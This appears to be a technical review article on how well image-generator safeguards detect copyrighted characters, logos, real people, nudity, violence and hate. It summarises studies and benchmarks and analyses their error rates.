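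Borderline cases are also hard to judge in text. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), a study of copyright under EU law, found that a language model was better at recognising very high or very low similarity than at judging cases in between. Experts also disagree about when a character is distinctive enough to deserve protection.

A company's own safeguards also create near misses. According to He and colleagues, a language model used with DALL·E was instructed to replace a copyrighted character in the prompt with a different one that had, say, another colour or hairstyle. When they imitated this on Playground v2.5, the number of characters detected fell from about 30 to 14. Adding the character's name and typical keywords as negative prompts reduced it to about 4. The pictures still matched general descriptions such as "cartoon mouse" at least as well as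 before. A user who asked for Mario would often get a different plumber, which the output filter would have to allow.

### Matching a character against stored pictures

Comparing a generated image with reference pictures of Mario can help software tell him from other plumbers, but the result depends on the comparison method. Meta's copy detector SSCD, for instance, treats a new picture of the same subject as a non-match.

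*CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested SSCD on ten cartoon characters and ten artworks. For each, the researchers picked one infringing and one harmless picture from each of three generators, giving 60 pictures of characters and 60 of artworks. SSCD classified 90% of the artwork pictures correctly but only 58% of the character pictures, where guessing would get 50%. A generated imitation of a painting tends to keep the painting's composition, whereas a character such as Mickey Mouse can appear in any composition.

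Liu and colleagues did much better with a system built on GPT-4o, which compares the new picture with the original. It first describes their composition, colours and other elements, and discards those too generic for copyright to protect. Three copies of the model then score the similarity and revise their scores in light of each other's reasons, for up to five rounds. Another copy makes the final decision. This system classified 55 of the 60 character pictures correctly.

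The test is small, and the result depends on how closely the hand-picked harmless pictures resembled the characters. The system must also be given the original to compare against. A commercial filter would first have to find the right character among thousands, then pay for several model calls per picture. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) used human judges instead of automatic ones, on the grounds that vision-language models raise false alarms and distance measures miss obvious infringements.

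A much simpler system appears to have almost solved the problem for video. Chowdhury and Tonmoy (2026), in *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos*, collected five reference pictures for each of 50 copyrighted concepts, mostly characters. They trained a small neural network to give pictures of the same concept similar embeddings. To check a video, the system averages the embeddings of all its frames and finds the nearest reference picture. If the similarity is at least 0.77, it flags the video and shows the reference as evidence. In the test, it flagged 138 of 139 copyrighted videos and none of the 112 controls, an accuracy of 99.6%.

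The copyrighted videos and the controls came from different generators. For each copyrighted video, Chowdhury and Tonmoy took one of the reference pictures, altered it with Stable Diffusion XL and animated the result with Stable Video Diffusion. For the controls, they gave text descriptions of invented characters to another generator, Zeroscope. Only the first pipeline starts from a picture, although they sometimes describe the two as identical. Videos from different generators can differ in sharpness, colour and movement, any of which could affect the embedding.

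The network never trained on the videos, so it did not learn to recognise the generators directly. But Chowdhury and Tonmoy set the threshold using videos with the same split between generators, and it may simply separate animated pictures from Zeroscope's output. Half of the comparisons needed to find out are missing:

| | Animated from a picture | Generated from text by Zeroscope |
|---|---|---|
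| Copyrighted character | 138 of 139 flagged | not tested |
| Invented character | not tested | 0 of 112 flagged |

To fill the gaps, Chowdhury and Tonmoy could draw the invented characters and animate them in the same way as the copyrighted ones, then have Zeroscope generate the copyrighted characters from text. If the system recognises characters, it should flag the copyrighted characters however the video was made, and none of the invented ones. If it responds to how the video was made, it will flag the animated invented characters and miss Zeroscope's Batman. Testers would first need to watch the Zeroscope videos to confirm that they show Batman.

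Even then, each copyrighted video would still derive from a picture in the reference set, so the system might be finding an altered copy of that picture rather than recognising the character. Chowdhury and Tonmoy could check this by storing five pictures of a character and animating a sixth. They should also include controls that closely resemble the originals, since their generic controls are easy to tell apart from them.

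Zero false alarms among 112 videos also doesn't establish that the false-positive rate is near zero. A filter with a rate of 2.7% would make no errors on 112 harmless videos about one time in twenty. Chowdhury and Tonmoy call the benchmark a pilot study and say that its construction may have influenced the accuracy. For now, it shows that simple matching can trace a lightly altered picture into a video.

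### Is character filtering trivial?

In early 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Generative AI's end-run around copyright won't be resolved by the courts* that companies could easily stop generators from showing copyrighted characters. Their evidence was that ChatGPT recognised the characters in each of nine Midjourney pictures published by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen. They concluded that it was "trivial to build a classifier" for such characters, though they noted that some experts disagreed about how easy it was to prevent infringing outputs. They considered the use of creative work for training a far more serious harm, which an output filter would not address.

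In *No, multimodal ChatGPT is not going to “trivially” solve Generative AI's copyright problems*, Marcus replied that he and Southen had deliberately chosen some of the most iconic cases they could find. Southen spent about 45 minutes testing ChatGPT on other Midjourney pictures. It identified some, but gave vague or wrong answers for others, including characters that Marcus said his children would have known at once. It also struggled with one of Southen's own designs for the film *Jupiter Ascending*. Marcus expected such a filter to raise false alarms on original work, and wondered whether companies could afford to run it on every picture. He accepted that the task might be trivial for the most popular characters in their most typical form.

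Neither side's examples prove much. A system that succeeds nine times out of nine could still have a true recall of little more than 70%. Since every picture contained a copyrighted character, a program that always answered yes would have had the same score. Southen's trial was short and informal, and Marcus does not give a count of successes and failures.

The later studies support Narayanan and Kapoor on recall, at least for famous characters. An off-the-shelf VLM caught nearly every Spider-Man and Superman. But the studies support Marcus on false alarms, which could not have been measured from the nine pictures. Even the best single result among lookalikes in the study by Xu and colleagues had many false alarms. GPT-4o mini had 93% recall for Mario, but it also flagged about 36% of the near misses, which implies a d′ of about 1.8. If an operator tolerated false alarms on only 1% of such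 near misses, recall would fall to about 30%, assuming the scores follow two normal curves.

Marcus's point about lesser-known works is harder to judge. Hoag and colleagues found recognisable characters, people and logos 1.7 times as often when they prompted for the more popular ones. The generators may have drawn the obscure ones badly, or the VLM that judged the pictures may have failed to recognise them. Both probably happened to some extent, because both kinds of model learn from the web, where obscure characters have fewer captioned pictures.

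Filters therefore catch famous characters reliably, but they also block many pictures of other characters in similar costumes. How many they block wrongly depends on the generator. Five human judges recognised Superman in 93.8% of the pictures that Xu and colleagues made with Stable Diffusion XL, but in only 6.4% when his name was a negative prompt. Out of 1,000 pictures made with the negative prompt, a filter with Claude 3.5's error rates would catch all 64 that show Superman. It would also flag about 830 pictures of other heroes, so only about one blocked picture in 14 would show Superman.

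## Logos and real people

A company logo should be easier for software to recognise than any cartoon character, because its owner publishes one official design that is repeated on signs and packaging. Faces vary more, with age, light and expression, but after decades of work, face recognition performs very well on good photographs. Even so, a Sony AI study by Hoag and colleagues, published in July 2026, found that image generators produce recognisable logos more often than characters, and recognisable celebrities much less often. Most of this evidence concerns what companies choose to block and what generators can draw.

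### How Sony AI tested fourteen generators

The 201 targets were 46 celebrities, 43 comic, cartoon and manga characters, 39 commercial logos, 38 superheroes and villains, and 35 video game characters. They included Taylor Swift, Mickey Mouse and Tata Motors. Hoag and colleagues used Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, to list better-known and lesser-known names from Western and Eastern countries, then checked the list by hand.

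Each target had nine prompts. One named the target, as in "A depiction of Daniel Craig (real-life celebrity - Actor)". Two added a description to the name. The other six left out the name and described the target's appearance in about 30 words, about 60 words or a list of up to 50 keywords. In March 2026, the researchers sent all 1,809 prompts to eleven commercial generators and three open ones, and requested two pictures for each prompt unless the service refused the first.

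The refusal rate is the share of prompts for which a service returned a content-moderation error instead of a picture. The occurrence rate is the share of all prompts, including refused ones, that led to a picture in which the judge, a VLM, recognised a protected character, person or logo. A service can therefore lower its occurrence rate just by refusing more prompts. Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused 50% of prompts and had an occurrence rate of 17%, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 refused 1% and had an occurrence rate of 41%. The gap is much narrower among accepted prompts, about 34% of which produced a recognisable target with Titan and about 41% with Stable Diffusion.

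DALL·E 3 refused only 11% of prompts, yet its occurrence rate was just 18%. This may be because protected characters in its prompts are replaced, which leads to a picture instead of a refusal. A model can therefore have an active safeguard even when its refusal rate is low.

### Logos get through because few companies block them

The strictest services, Titan Image G2, Amazon's Nova Canvas and Runway's Gen-4 Image, refused at most 2% of prompts for logos but roughly 30% to 70% of prompts in the other four categories. When a prompt named its target, they refused nearly every character and celebrity but accepted most prompts for logos. Logos make up 39 of the 201 targets, so a service that refused every other name and no logos would refuse 81% of prompts that name their target, close to the measured rate of around 80%.

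Poor image recognition cannot explain this pattern, because prompts are plain text and a company that blocks "Wonder Woman" could block "Nike" in the same way. These companies have apparently decided not to. Hoag and colleagues do not give a reason, but many paying customers are probably designers and marketers who want their own brand in the picture, and a filter cannot determine whether a user has permission to use a logo.

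DALL·E 3 was the exception, refusing 24% of logo prompts, more than in any other category. Most of these refusals must have been for prompts that included the brand's name, because it refused only 6% of the 60-word descriptions and 1% of the keyword lists. OpenAI's newer GPT Image 1 refused almost none of the logo descriptions and drew a recognisable logo for more than half of them, although OpenAI still had the ability to block brand names.

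The table gives averages over all fourteen generators for the 60-word descriptions, which never named the target.

| Target | Refused | Recognisable target drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Superheroes and villains | 15% | 48% |
| Comic, cartoon and manga characters | 9% | 27% |
| Video game characters | 8% | 28% |
| Celebrities | 6% | 8% |
| Logos | 2% | 31% |

Superheroes also had the highest refusal rate under the other kinds of prompt. Both Amazon models refused more than half of all superhero prompts, and superheroes were the only category that Google's Imagen 3 and 4 refused more than 5% of the time. Descriptive prompts produced superheroes more often than logos. But logos appeared most often across all prompts, so their lead must come from prompts that named the brand, which the strict services accepted.

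These refusal rates may be somewhat higher than ordinary users would see. The named prompts also gave the target's category and origin, and a language model wrote the descriptions. Hoag and colleagues note that both choices could have made the safeguards more likely to react.

### Why celebrities seldom appeared

Celebrities had the second-lowest refusal rate and by far the lowest occurrence rate. Hoag and colleagues show what happened to the remaining prompts with three examples. Each has 56 attempts, one for every combination of fourteen generators and four kinds of prompt.

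| Target | Refused | Recognised by the judge | Delivered but not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple logo | 4 | 34 | 18 |
| Wonder Woman | 15 | 40 | 1 |
| Daniel Craig | 7 | 19 | 30 |

One prompt described Craig as a tall, lean actor with short dark hair, blue eyes, a strong jaw and perhaps some stubble. That fits thousands of men, and if the generator draws one of the others, an output filter has no likeness of Craig to detect. The equivalent description of Wonder Woman wrongly gave her golden hair, but it also mentioned her tiara, lasso and red, blue and gold costume. A few words can specify a costume, but the small differences in proportion that distinguish Craig's face are hard to put into words.

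Vague prompts may be only part of the explanation. Hoag and colleagues suggest that developers may have removed celebrities from the training data, trained their models to forget certain faces, or altered faces in finished pictures. The judge may also have failed to recognise some people. The study compares the judge's accuracy on generated and web pictures, but not on faces and logos, so it is hard to say how many celebrities the judge missed.

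Google's Nano Banana refused 34% of the 60-word descriptions of celebrities but 4% of the keyword lists, perhaps because a prompt filter reacted to full sentences about "this actor". The figures for Nano Banana are less certain than those for the other models, because it had no error code for moderation and Hoag and colleagues counted its "unknown" errors as refusals.

Services refused prompts for better-known targets 1.2 times as often as for lesser-known ones, a smaller difference than the researchers expected, since they had assumed that blocklists would concentrate on famous names. Better-known targets still appeared in outputs 1.7 times as often, and refusals can only have narrowed that gap. Even the lesser-known targets were familiar enough for a small language model to list, so the study provides little evidence about truly obscure ones. Refusal and appearance rates were similar for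 Western and Eastern targets.

### How good the judge was

To choose the judge, Hoag and colleagues tested fourteen VLMs on 14,809 pictures. They generated 8,881 of these with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and found the other 5,928 on the web. People checked each picture for its intended target. Every prompt named the target, but 4,735 of the generated pictures, more than half, did not show it.

The researchers ranked the VLMs mainly by F1, a combined measure of precision and recall:

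F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best-performing model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, had an F1 of 71.3% and an accuracy of 67.7%. When it correctly reported a single target, it gave the right name 89.6% of the time.

An F1 of 71.3% is only about 8 points higher than a program would get by answering "yes" to every picture. The target was present in 6,885 pictures, or 46.5%, so that program would have a precision of 46.5%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 63%. The weakest of the fourteen VLMs scored lower than this, at 57.8%. A program that always answered "no" would have an accuracy of 53.5%.

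The winner's F1 and accuracy imply that its recall was about 86% and its precision about 61%, and that it reported a protected character, person or logo in nearly half of the pictures labelled negative.

Some of those apparent false alarms were probably correct. According to the appendix, human labellers recorded whether a picture contained its own intended target, but the VLM had to look for any protected character, person or logo. Suppose a web search for Luigi returned a picture of Mario. The label would be negative because Luigi was absent, and a VLM that recognised Mario would be marked wrong. The test does include such pictures, since the appendix has a chart of negative images that contain several protected targets. The true precision is therefore higher than 61%, but measuring the difference would require relabelling the negatives.

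On the other hand, recall may be too high, because Hoag and colleagues kept positive pictures only for targets that had at least ten. This left 123 of the 201 targets, presumably the easiest to find or draw.

The judge also seems to have made fewer false identifications during the audit than the test implies. It reported a recognisable target for only 8% of the prompts that described a celebrity in 60 words, so it cannot have been naming half of the strangers in the pictures. Its apparent false alarms must mostly have involved other kinds of picture.

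### Matching an enrolled face

A face matcher can find anyone whose picture the operator has stored, whereas a VLM can recognise only the celebrities it learned about in training. The matcher crops and aligns a face, converts it to an embedding with a neural network, and compares that with the stored embedding, called a template. Adding a new person requires only a new template, not retraining. Developers train the network on many photographs of each person so that it places different photographs of the same face close together, whereas the copy detector SSCD learns to keep them apart.

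YouTube uses this method in its likeness detection tool, which searches uploaded videos for AI-made or AI-altered versions of people who have signed up. According to YouTube's help page, adults sign up by submitting a government ID and a short selfie video. YouTube builds the template from the selfie video and from pictures of the person's face in their own uploads. It then scans each new video once for a match with any enrolled person. A generator could check its own outputs in the same way.

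According to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026), YouTube opened its likeness detection tool to creators in its revenue-sharing programme in October 2025, to a group of politicians and journalists in March 2026, to talent agencies and the entertainers they represent in April, and to all creators aged 18 or over in May. The tool is still unavailable in some countries. In September, YouTube added voice recognition to make matches more accurate, according to *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026). On 4 December, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026) announced a separate tool for singing voices.

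A person enrolled in YouTube's face matching reviews each match and can request the video's removal. YouTube may refuse, for example because the video is a parody. The number of removals is therefore a poor measure of how well the matching works.

Since August 2026, a likeness claim on YouTube can block a video completely. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) lists the grounds on which the uploader can dispute a claim: the person consented; the video is parody, satire or in the public interest; the footage is genuine; or the person does not appear in it. The uploader alleges that the software confused two faces only in the last case. Disputes about genuine footage arise because recognising a person and recognising an AI-made picture are separate tasks. YouTube warns enrolled people that the tool may show them real clips of themselves.

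The help page gives no error rates, only a warning that the tool can miss altered videos. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) used four other face matchers, all commercial, on photographs of the quality that people supply when they enrol. With a threshold that allowed only one false match in a million comparisons, the algorithms missed no more than 1% of true matches. If the scores for true and false matches each follow a normal curve, that requires a d′ of about 7, compared with 1.8 for the best VLM result on Mario and his lookalikes. Frames from a compressed video, with the face turned away or half in shadow, would give worse results.

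### Why "any public figure" is a harder target

No visible feature distinguishes a senator's face from an accountant's, so a filter for "any public figure" needs a list of people. Somebody has to decide who belongs on it, find good reference pictures and keep both up to date. YouTube's enrolment process avoids all three problems because people volunteer and supply the pictures. Companies can also build a list without enrolment. Meta, for example, has compared faces in suspected scam advertisements with public figures' profile pictures on Facebook and Instagram.

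A longer list of people also produces more false matches, because each face in a new picture is compared with more of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that a stranger's face matches at least one of N stored people is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, where f is the false-match rate for a single comparison.

| People on the list | f = 1 in 10,000 | f = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
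| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 9.5% |

A match threshold strict enough for one actor would produce too many false matches to be useful for a list of 100,000 public figures. Checking a large number of uploads against one enrolled person has a similar effect. If a day's videos contained ten million different faces, a false-match rate of one in a million would put about ten strangers a day in that person's review queue. One person can dismiss ten strangers quickly, but a generator that blocked pictures automatically would have no reviewer to correct its false matches.

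### Twins, makeup and anime

The false-match rates above apply to random strangers. At the same threshold, algorithms can falsely match lookalikes far more often. *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (Zang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. At a threshold where algorithms mistook one pair of strangers in 10,000 for the same person, most accepted one identical twin as the other 98% to 99% of the time. The best algorithm did so 47.5% of the time.

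Zang and colleagues also collected photographs of 80 pairs of celebrity twins and tested whether current matchers could tell if two pictures showed the same person. The best accuracy was just over 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. In 43 of the pairs, the twins could be distinguished by a mole, freckle or other skin mark, but the matchers did not use these marks. In an older experiment with different photographs, 25 volunteers with unlimited time averaged 93%, and they often mentioned moles, scars or freckles when they were right.

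Identical twins account for only three or four births in every thousand, and another study that Zang and colleagues cite found that unrelated lookalikes are quite rare. A face matcher therefore meets far fewer natural lookalikes than a superhero filter does, since many characters are muscular and wear capes. Generated faces could change this, because a user can keep asking for someone who looks almost like a particular actor. The tests on twins suggest that a matcher would flag many of the results, and the operator would then have to decide whether to treat a near match as a depiction of that actor.

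Stylised portraits cause the opposite error, in which a person fails to match their own template. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AIFR*, used generators to add makeup to some portraits and turn others into anime, then compared the results with ordinary photographs of the same people. ArcFace, a widely used face recognition model, found 66.1% of true matches on average when allowed one false match in 10,000, but only 56.8% for makeup alone.

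The anime portraits must therefore have done better than the ones with makeup, which is surprising because anime changes a face far more. This may be because Dai and colleagues made the anime portraits with InstantID, a tool designed to preserve a person's identity from a single photograph. A caricature that exaggerates the nose and leaves out the cheekbones might be much harder to match.

To recover the lost matches, Dai and colleagues added a small correction module in the middle of ArcFace without changing the rest of the network. The module estimates how strongly the styling has distorted the features in each part of the face and shifts them back towards those of a plain photograph. It is trained on stylised and plain pictures of the same people, but afterwards it needs only the stylised picture. The existing templates still work, so an operator would not have to process every enrolled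 face again. The average share of true matches found rose to 90.3%, and the share for makeup alone reached 88.1%. The module also improved results for makeup styles and generators not used in training.

Both averages allow one false match in 10,000, which is too many when checking against a long list. Under the model of two normal curves, ArcFace's 66.1% corresponds to a d′ of about 4.1, so at one false match in a million it would find only about 27% of the stylised portraits, or about 60% with the correction. At that same false match rate, the commercial matchers found at least 99% of matches in enrolment-quality photographs.

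Faces in paintings are even harder to recognise. *ArtFace* (2025), a study of historical portraits, improved on earlier methods by combining face recognition with a general vision-language model. It attributes the remaining difficulty to the shortage of labelled paintings, the variety of styles and the painter's freedom to interpret the sitter. Google limits its celebrity filter to photorealistic pictures, which excludes caricatures and paintings, the portraits on which a face matcher is least reliable.

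## Nudity, violence and hate

Filters for violence, nudity and hate rely on trained classifiers or VLMs, because nobody can list every violent picture in the way one can list the people a face matcher should detect. One model usually covers several categories, which makes it easy to compare them and find, for example, that the model does well on nudity and badly on hate.

### Eight classifiers and eleven categories

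Qu, Shen and colleagues (*UnsafeBench*, 2024) tested eight classifiers on eleven categories from OpenAI's DALL·E content policy. They used 158 search terms based on the category definitions to find pictures. Half came from LAION-5B, a collection of web pictures, and half from Lexica, a gallery of pictures made with generators such as Stable Diffusion. Two of the researchers labelled each picture as safe, unsafe or unusable, and a third voted when they disagreed. Removing the unusable pictures left 10,146, of which 4,048 were unsafe.

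Five of the classifiers were small, conventional models. NudeNet, NSFW_Detector and Stable Diffusion's own filter mainly cover sexual content. Q16 covers a wide range of "morally negative" images but not sexual ones, and MultiHeaded learned several categories from generated pictures. The other three were general VLMs: LLaVA, InstructBLIP and OpenAI's GPT-4V. Qu and colleagues gave each VLM three differently worded prompts and took the majority answer.

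The table shows F1, which combines precision and recall, for six of the categories. Each average includes only the classifiers that cover that category.

| Category | Classifiers | Average F1 | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocking | 5 | 0.77 | 0.84 (GPT-4V) |
| Sexual | 7 | 0.76 | 0.85 (GPT-4V) |
| Violence | 5 | 0.60 | 0.74 (GPT-4V) |
| Self-harm | 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 (GPT-4V, LLaVA) |
| Harassment | 5 | 0.43 | 0.68 (GPT-4V) |
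| Hate | 5 | 0.35 | 0.53 (Q16) |

Q16 missed 31% of the hateful pictures and flagged 17% of the harmless ones. GPT-4V missed 14% but flagged 43% of the harmless ones. Both models missed 58 of the same hateful pictures, some of which showed tattooed swastikas or the "Happy Merchant", an antisemitic caricature that circulates on the forum 4chan.

These scores exaggerate the difference between sexual and hateful images, because F1 also depends on the share of test pictures that are unsafe. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) reports 683 unsafe pictures among the 1,054 in the sexual category, or 65%. A program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.79 there, higher than the average of the seven real classifiers. For hate, the published error rates imply that only about 16% of the pictures were hateful, so the same program would score about 0.27.

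Separation (d′) does not depend on the share of unsafe pictures. Q16's error rates for hate correspond to a d′ of about 1.5. Panchal and colleagues, whose employer has a competing product, tested the moderation VLM LlavaGuard on the sexual category. Its accuracy of 80.4% and F1 of 84.6% imply that it caught 83% of the unsafe pictures and flagged about 25% of the harmless ones, which gives a d′ of only about 1.6.

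The sexual category is difficult in this test because the harmless pictures also came from searches for unsafe terms, so many of them probably resemble sexual content. Ordinary pictures are much easier to classify. When Panchal and colleagues ran their models on 11,685 pictures without people, each model classified about 99% of them as safe.

### Generated pictures and photographs

Several classifiers did worse on generated pictures than on photographs and other pictures from the web. In the sexual category, F1 fell from 0.83 to 0.73 for Stable Diffusion's filter, from 0.78 to 0.68 for NSFW_Detector and from 0.65 to 0.60 for NudeNet. NSFW_Detector and NudeNet were trained only on real-world pictures.

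A different share of unsafe pictures in the generated half cannot explain this, because it would have moved all the scores in the same direction. MultiHeaded, which was trained on generated pictures, improved from 0.69 to 0.82, and LLaVA improved from 0.67 to 0.87.

Qu and colleagues noticed that many of the missed pictures showed nudity or violence in a painterly style, or consisted of four or nine small images in a grid. To test whether style and layout mattered, they took real photographs that the classifiers had recognised and used Stable Diffusion to turn them into oil paintings at six strengths of style. They also rearranged the photographs into grids. After discarding paintings whose content had changed, they had 17 originals and 153 variations. The classifiers generally recognised fewer of the variations as the style became stronger or the grid finer. The sample is small, but the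 experiment is more informative than a comparison of two collections, because the subject of each picture stayed the same.

### A body part and a hateful meaning

Current versions of NudeNet are object detectors. They draw boxes around parts of the body and label each one, for example as an exposed breast, a covered breast or a face. The operator decides which labels to block. Qu and colleagues tested an older version that gives the whole picture one score.

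Suppose NudeNet processes a picture of a woman on a beach and detects a face with a score of 0.97 and an exposed breast with a score of 0.92. If the operator blocks exposed breasts that score above 0.6, the filter blocks the picture. If the same woman wears a swimsuit, the label changes to a covered breast and the picture passes. The result doesn't depend on who she is, where she is or why someone made the picture. It depends on one visible body part that looks broadly similar from one person to the next.

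A newspaper might print a photograph of a swastika painted on a synagogue wall, captioned "Police are looking for the vandals", while someone else posts the same photograph with the caption "They had it coming". The newspaper is reporting an attack and the other person is approving of it, but a swastika detector would flag both because the image is identical.

An image can also be hateful without containing a hate symbol. A photograph of a family at dinner is harmless, and so is the sentence "Time to call pest control", but together they may compare an ethnic group to vermin. To recognise this, a filter has to read the sentence, work out which group the family appears to belong to and understand the comparison. A good VLM has all the information it needs to do this if the generator draws the words into the picture. If the user adds them after downloading it, the insult can't be detected by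 the generator's output filter, which never saw the words.

Sexual content is also harder to detect when it is in words. Panchal and colleagues selected 44 pictures from the sexual category in which the text mattered more than the image. LlavaGuard caught 56% of the unsafe ones. ShieldGemma 2, a moderation model from Google, caught 84%, but only 60% of the pictures it flagged were unsafe. Its developers had explicitly excluded harm that arises from combining image and text. NudeNet cannot read text, so it would miss an obscene message on a plain background.

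### Categories that the filter does not have

A low score for hate can also mean that the operator never built a detector for it. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested three moderation tools on 1,500 pictures from five open generators, each rated by at least four people. The table gives results for OpenAI's moderation service and Amazon's Rekognition.

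| Category | OpenAI: AUROC | OpenAI: recall | Rekognition: AUROC | Rekognition: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.92 | 30% | 0.83 | 71% |
| Violence | 0.94 | 69% | 0.81 | 63% |
| Self-harm | 0.95 | 15% | 0.71 | 65% |
| Hate | 0.49 | 4% | 0.53 | 7% |

OpenAI's service has no hate category for images, so Giakoumoglou and colleagues used its highest score in any other category. The resulting AUROC of 0.49, about chance, is what one would expect from scores for nudity and violence, and it doesn't measure how well OpenAI could detect hate if it added a category for it. The third tool, ShieldGemma, also has no hate category but reached 0.64.

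The low recall for sexual content has another cause, the threshold of 0.5. OpenAI's scores separate sexual pictures from harmless ones fairly well, but few sexual pictures scored high enough to pass. At that threshold, the service raised about one false alarm among some 1,300 pictures without sexual content, so an operator has room to lower the threshold and catch many of the missed pictures. The same is true of self-harm.

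Rekognition flagged only 7% of the hateful pictures, but every picture it flagged for hate was hateful. It has a label for hate symbols, and these results are what we would expect if it recognised only a few well-known emblems. Giakoumoglou and colleagues also show pictures that none of the three tools flagged despite recognisable references to hate groups. They suspect that misspelled or distorted lettering, which generators often produce, hides part of the message.

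The generators also affected the results, producing violent pictures for 89% of gore prompts but hateful pictures for only 46% of hate prompts. Without the human ratings, the filters would have seemed to miss many hateful pictures that the generators never made.

### Stable Diffusion's first filter

The filter that came with Stable Diffusion in 2022 deliberately left out violence. It used CLIP, an OpenAI model that gives a picture and a matching description similar embeddings. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) explains that the filter compared each new picture with stored embeddings of 17 concepts. If the picture was too close to any of them, the user received a black image.

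The developers released the embeddings without the words behind them. Later in 2022, Javier Rando and colleagues recovered the words by embedding many candidates and looking for matches. All 17 concepts were sexual, such as "nude" and "porn". Three further concepts described children and made the filter stricter when a picture resembled them, which is why some accounts give the total as 20. A picture of a mutilated body was close to none of these concepts, so the filter let it through. Better image recognition would not have helped, because the list had no concept that matched such a picture.

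Because the filter judges pictures by their closeness to a word, it also flags harmless ones. Leu and colleagues ran it on 11,106 harmless web pictures of people, and it flagged 4.7% of them, compared with 1.1% of pictures without people. It flagged 9.1% of pictures of children, and many of the children that the audited classifiers flagged were babies in nappies or without clothes. The filter also flagged doughnuts, sausages and bananas. Leu and colleagues covered random parts of such pictures to find which parts raised the score, and found that the hole raised it in pictures of doughnuts.

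Training a classifier on real examples removed the problem with food but introduced a worse one. A classifier from LAION, the organisation behind the picture collection, wrongly flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.7% of those of men. It seemed to react mainly to women's faces. Pornography on the web shows a lot of women, so a woman's face is a useful clue during training, even though it isn't evidence of nudity.

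### Guard models of 2025 and 2026

Recent moderation models, often called guard models, are mostly VLMs that can follow a written policy. *SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, compares many of them on separate image datasets. The table shows their F1 scores for pornography, hateful memes and violence.

| Model | Pornography | Hateful memes | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
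| GuardReasoner-VL | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| SingGuard-4B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

In Ant Group's results, GPT-5.1 did better on hateful memes than on any of the other five image tests, and Gemini 3 Pro did better on them than on pornography. This contradicts the researchers' claim that the memes were the hardest test for every model. The share of harmful pictures differs between tests, so small differences between scores on different tests mean little. SingGuard and another model both got perfect scores for violence, which suggests that this test was too easy.

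The memes come from a set that Facebook published in 2020. For many of the hateful memes, the set includes a harmless counterpart with the same caption on another picture, or the same picture with another caption. A model that uses only the picture or only the words would therefore do badly. The best current VLMs can apparently combine the two, although some may have been trained on these memes. Every image in the set also contains its caption, an advantage that generated pictures often lack.

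Results for text also suggest that hate is not always harder to detect than sexual content. In *Shieldstral* (2026), the Shieldstral model had an F1 of 94.6% for hate speech and 93.4% for adult sexual content, and another recent model, Nemotron 3.5, scored 97.9% and 95.4%. A written insult usually names the group and states the accusation, so the model has less to infer.

Smaller text models still detect sexual content better than hate. *Bielik Guard* (2026) describes a classifier for Polish whose larger version had an AUROC of 0.934 for hate and 0.993 for sexual content. Under the model of two normal curves, these figures give d′ values of about 2.1 and 3.5, so at a 1% false-positive rate the classifier would catch about 42% of hateful texts and 87% of sexual ones. Its developers attribute the lower score for hate to labels that are subjective and depend on context.

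Training data probably explains some of the difference for images. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trained a guard model on harmful pictures collected from the web. The training set contains 324,322 sexual pictures, 3,781 violent ones and 3,255 hateful ones, or about a hundred sexual pictures for every hateful one. The collection method may have made this worse, because a picture entered the set only if four VLMs all agreed that it belonged to the category. This excluded any hateful picture that one of the four failed to understand, so the guard model would learn mostly from obvious cases.

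Their written definition of hate also relies heavily on symbols, including swastikas, the Confederate flag and the skull and crossbones. A model that applied it literally would flag harmless images, such as a child's drawing of a pirate ship.

Scores on the whole of UnsafeBench vary much more than those for single categories. In *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), the F1 of recent models ranges from 23% to 85%, while a program that flagged everything would reach about 57%. GPT-5.1 scored only 54% in Ant Group's test, although GPT-4V, a much older model, had scored 71% in the original study. OpenAI's models are unlikely to have become worse at recognising pictures. Qu and colleagues had given GPT-4V the definition of each category, and its score dropped to 61% without the definitions. Several categories, such as political images and spam, cover content that a model would not label unsafe unless instructed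 to.

### Consent, medical purpose, art and age

Nudity is easy to detect when the operator wants to block all of it. But most rules make exceptions, and these usually depend on something the body in the picture does not show.

In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer, combining eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. Facebook's software removed the post, although the company's rules allowed nipples in posts about breast cancer. The detector had correctly identified the nipples but had not taken account of the words "breast cancer", which appeared in the picture in Portuguese. In January 2021, the Oversight Board ruled against the removal and told Facebook to improve its recognition of text in pictures. A current VLM could probably apply this exception, because the evidence is in the image.

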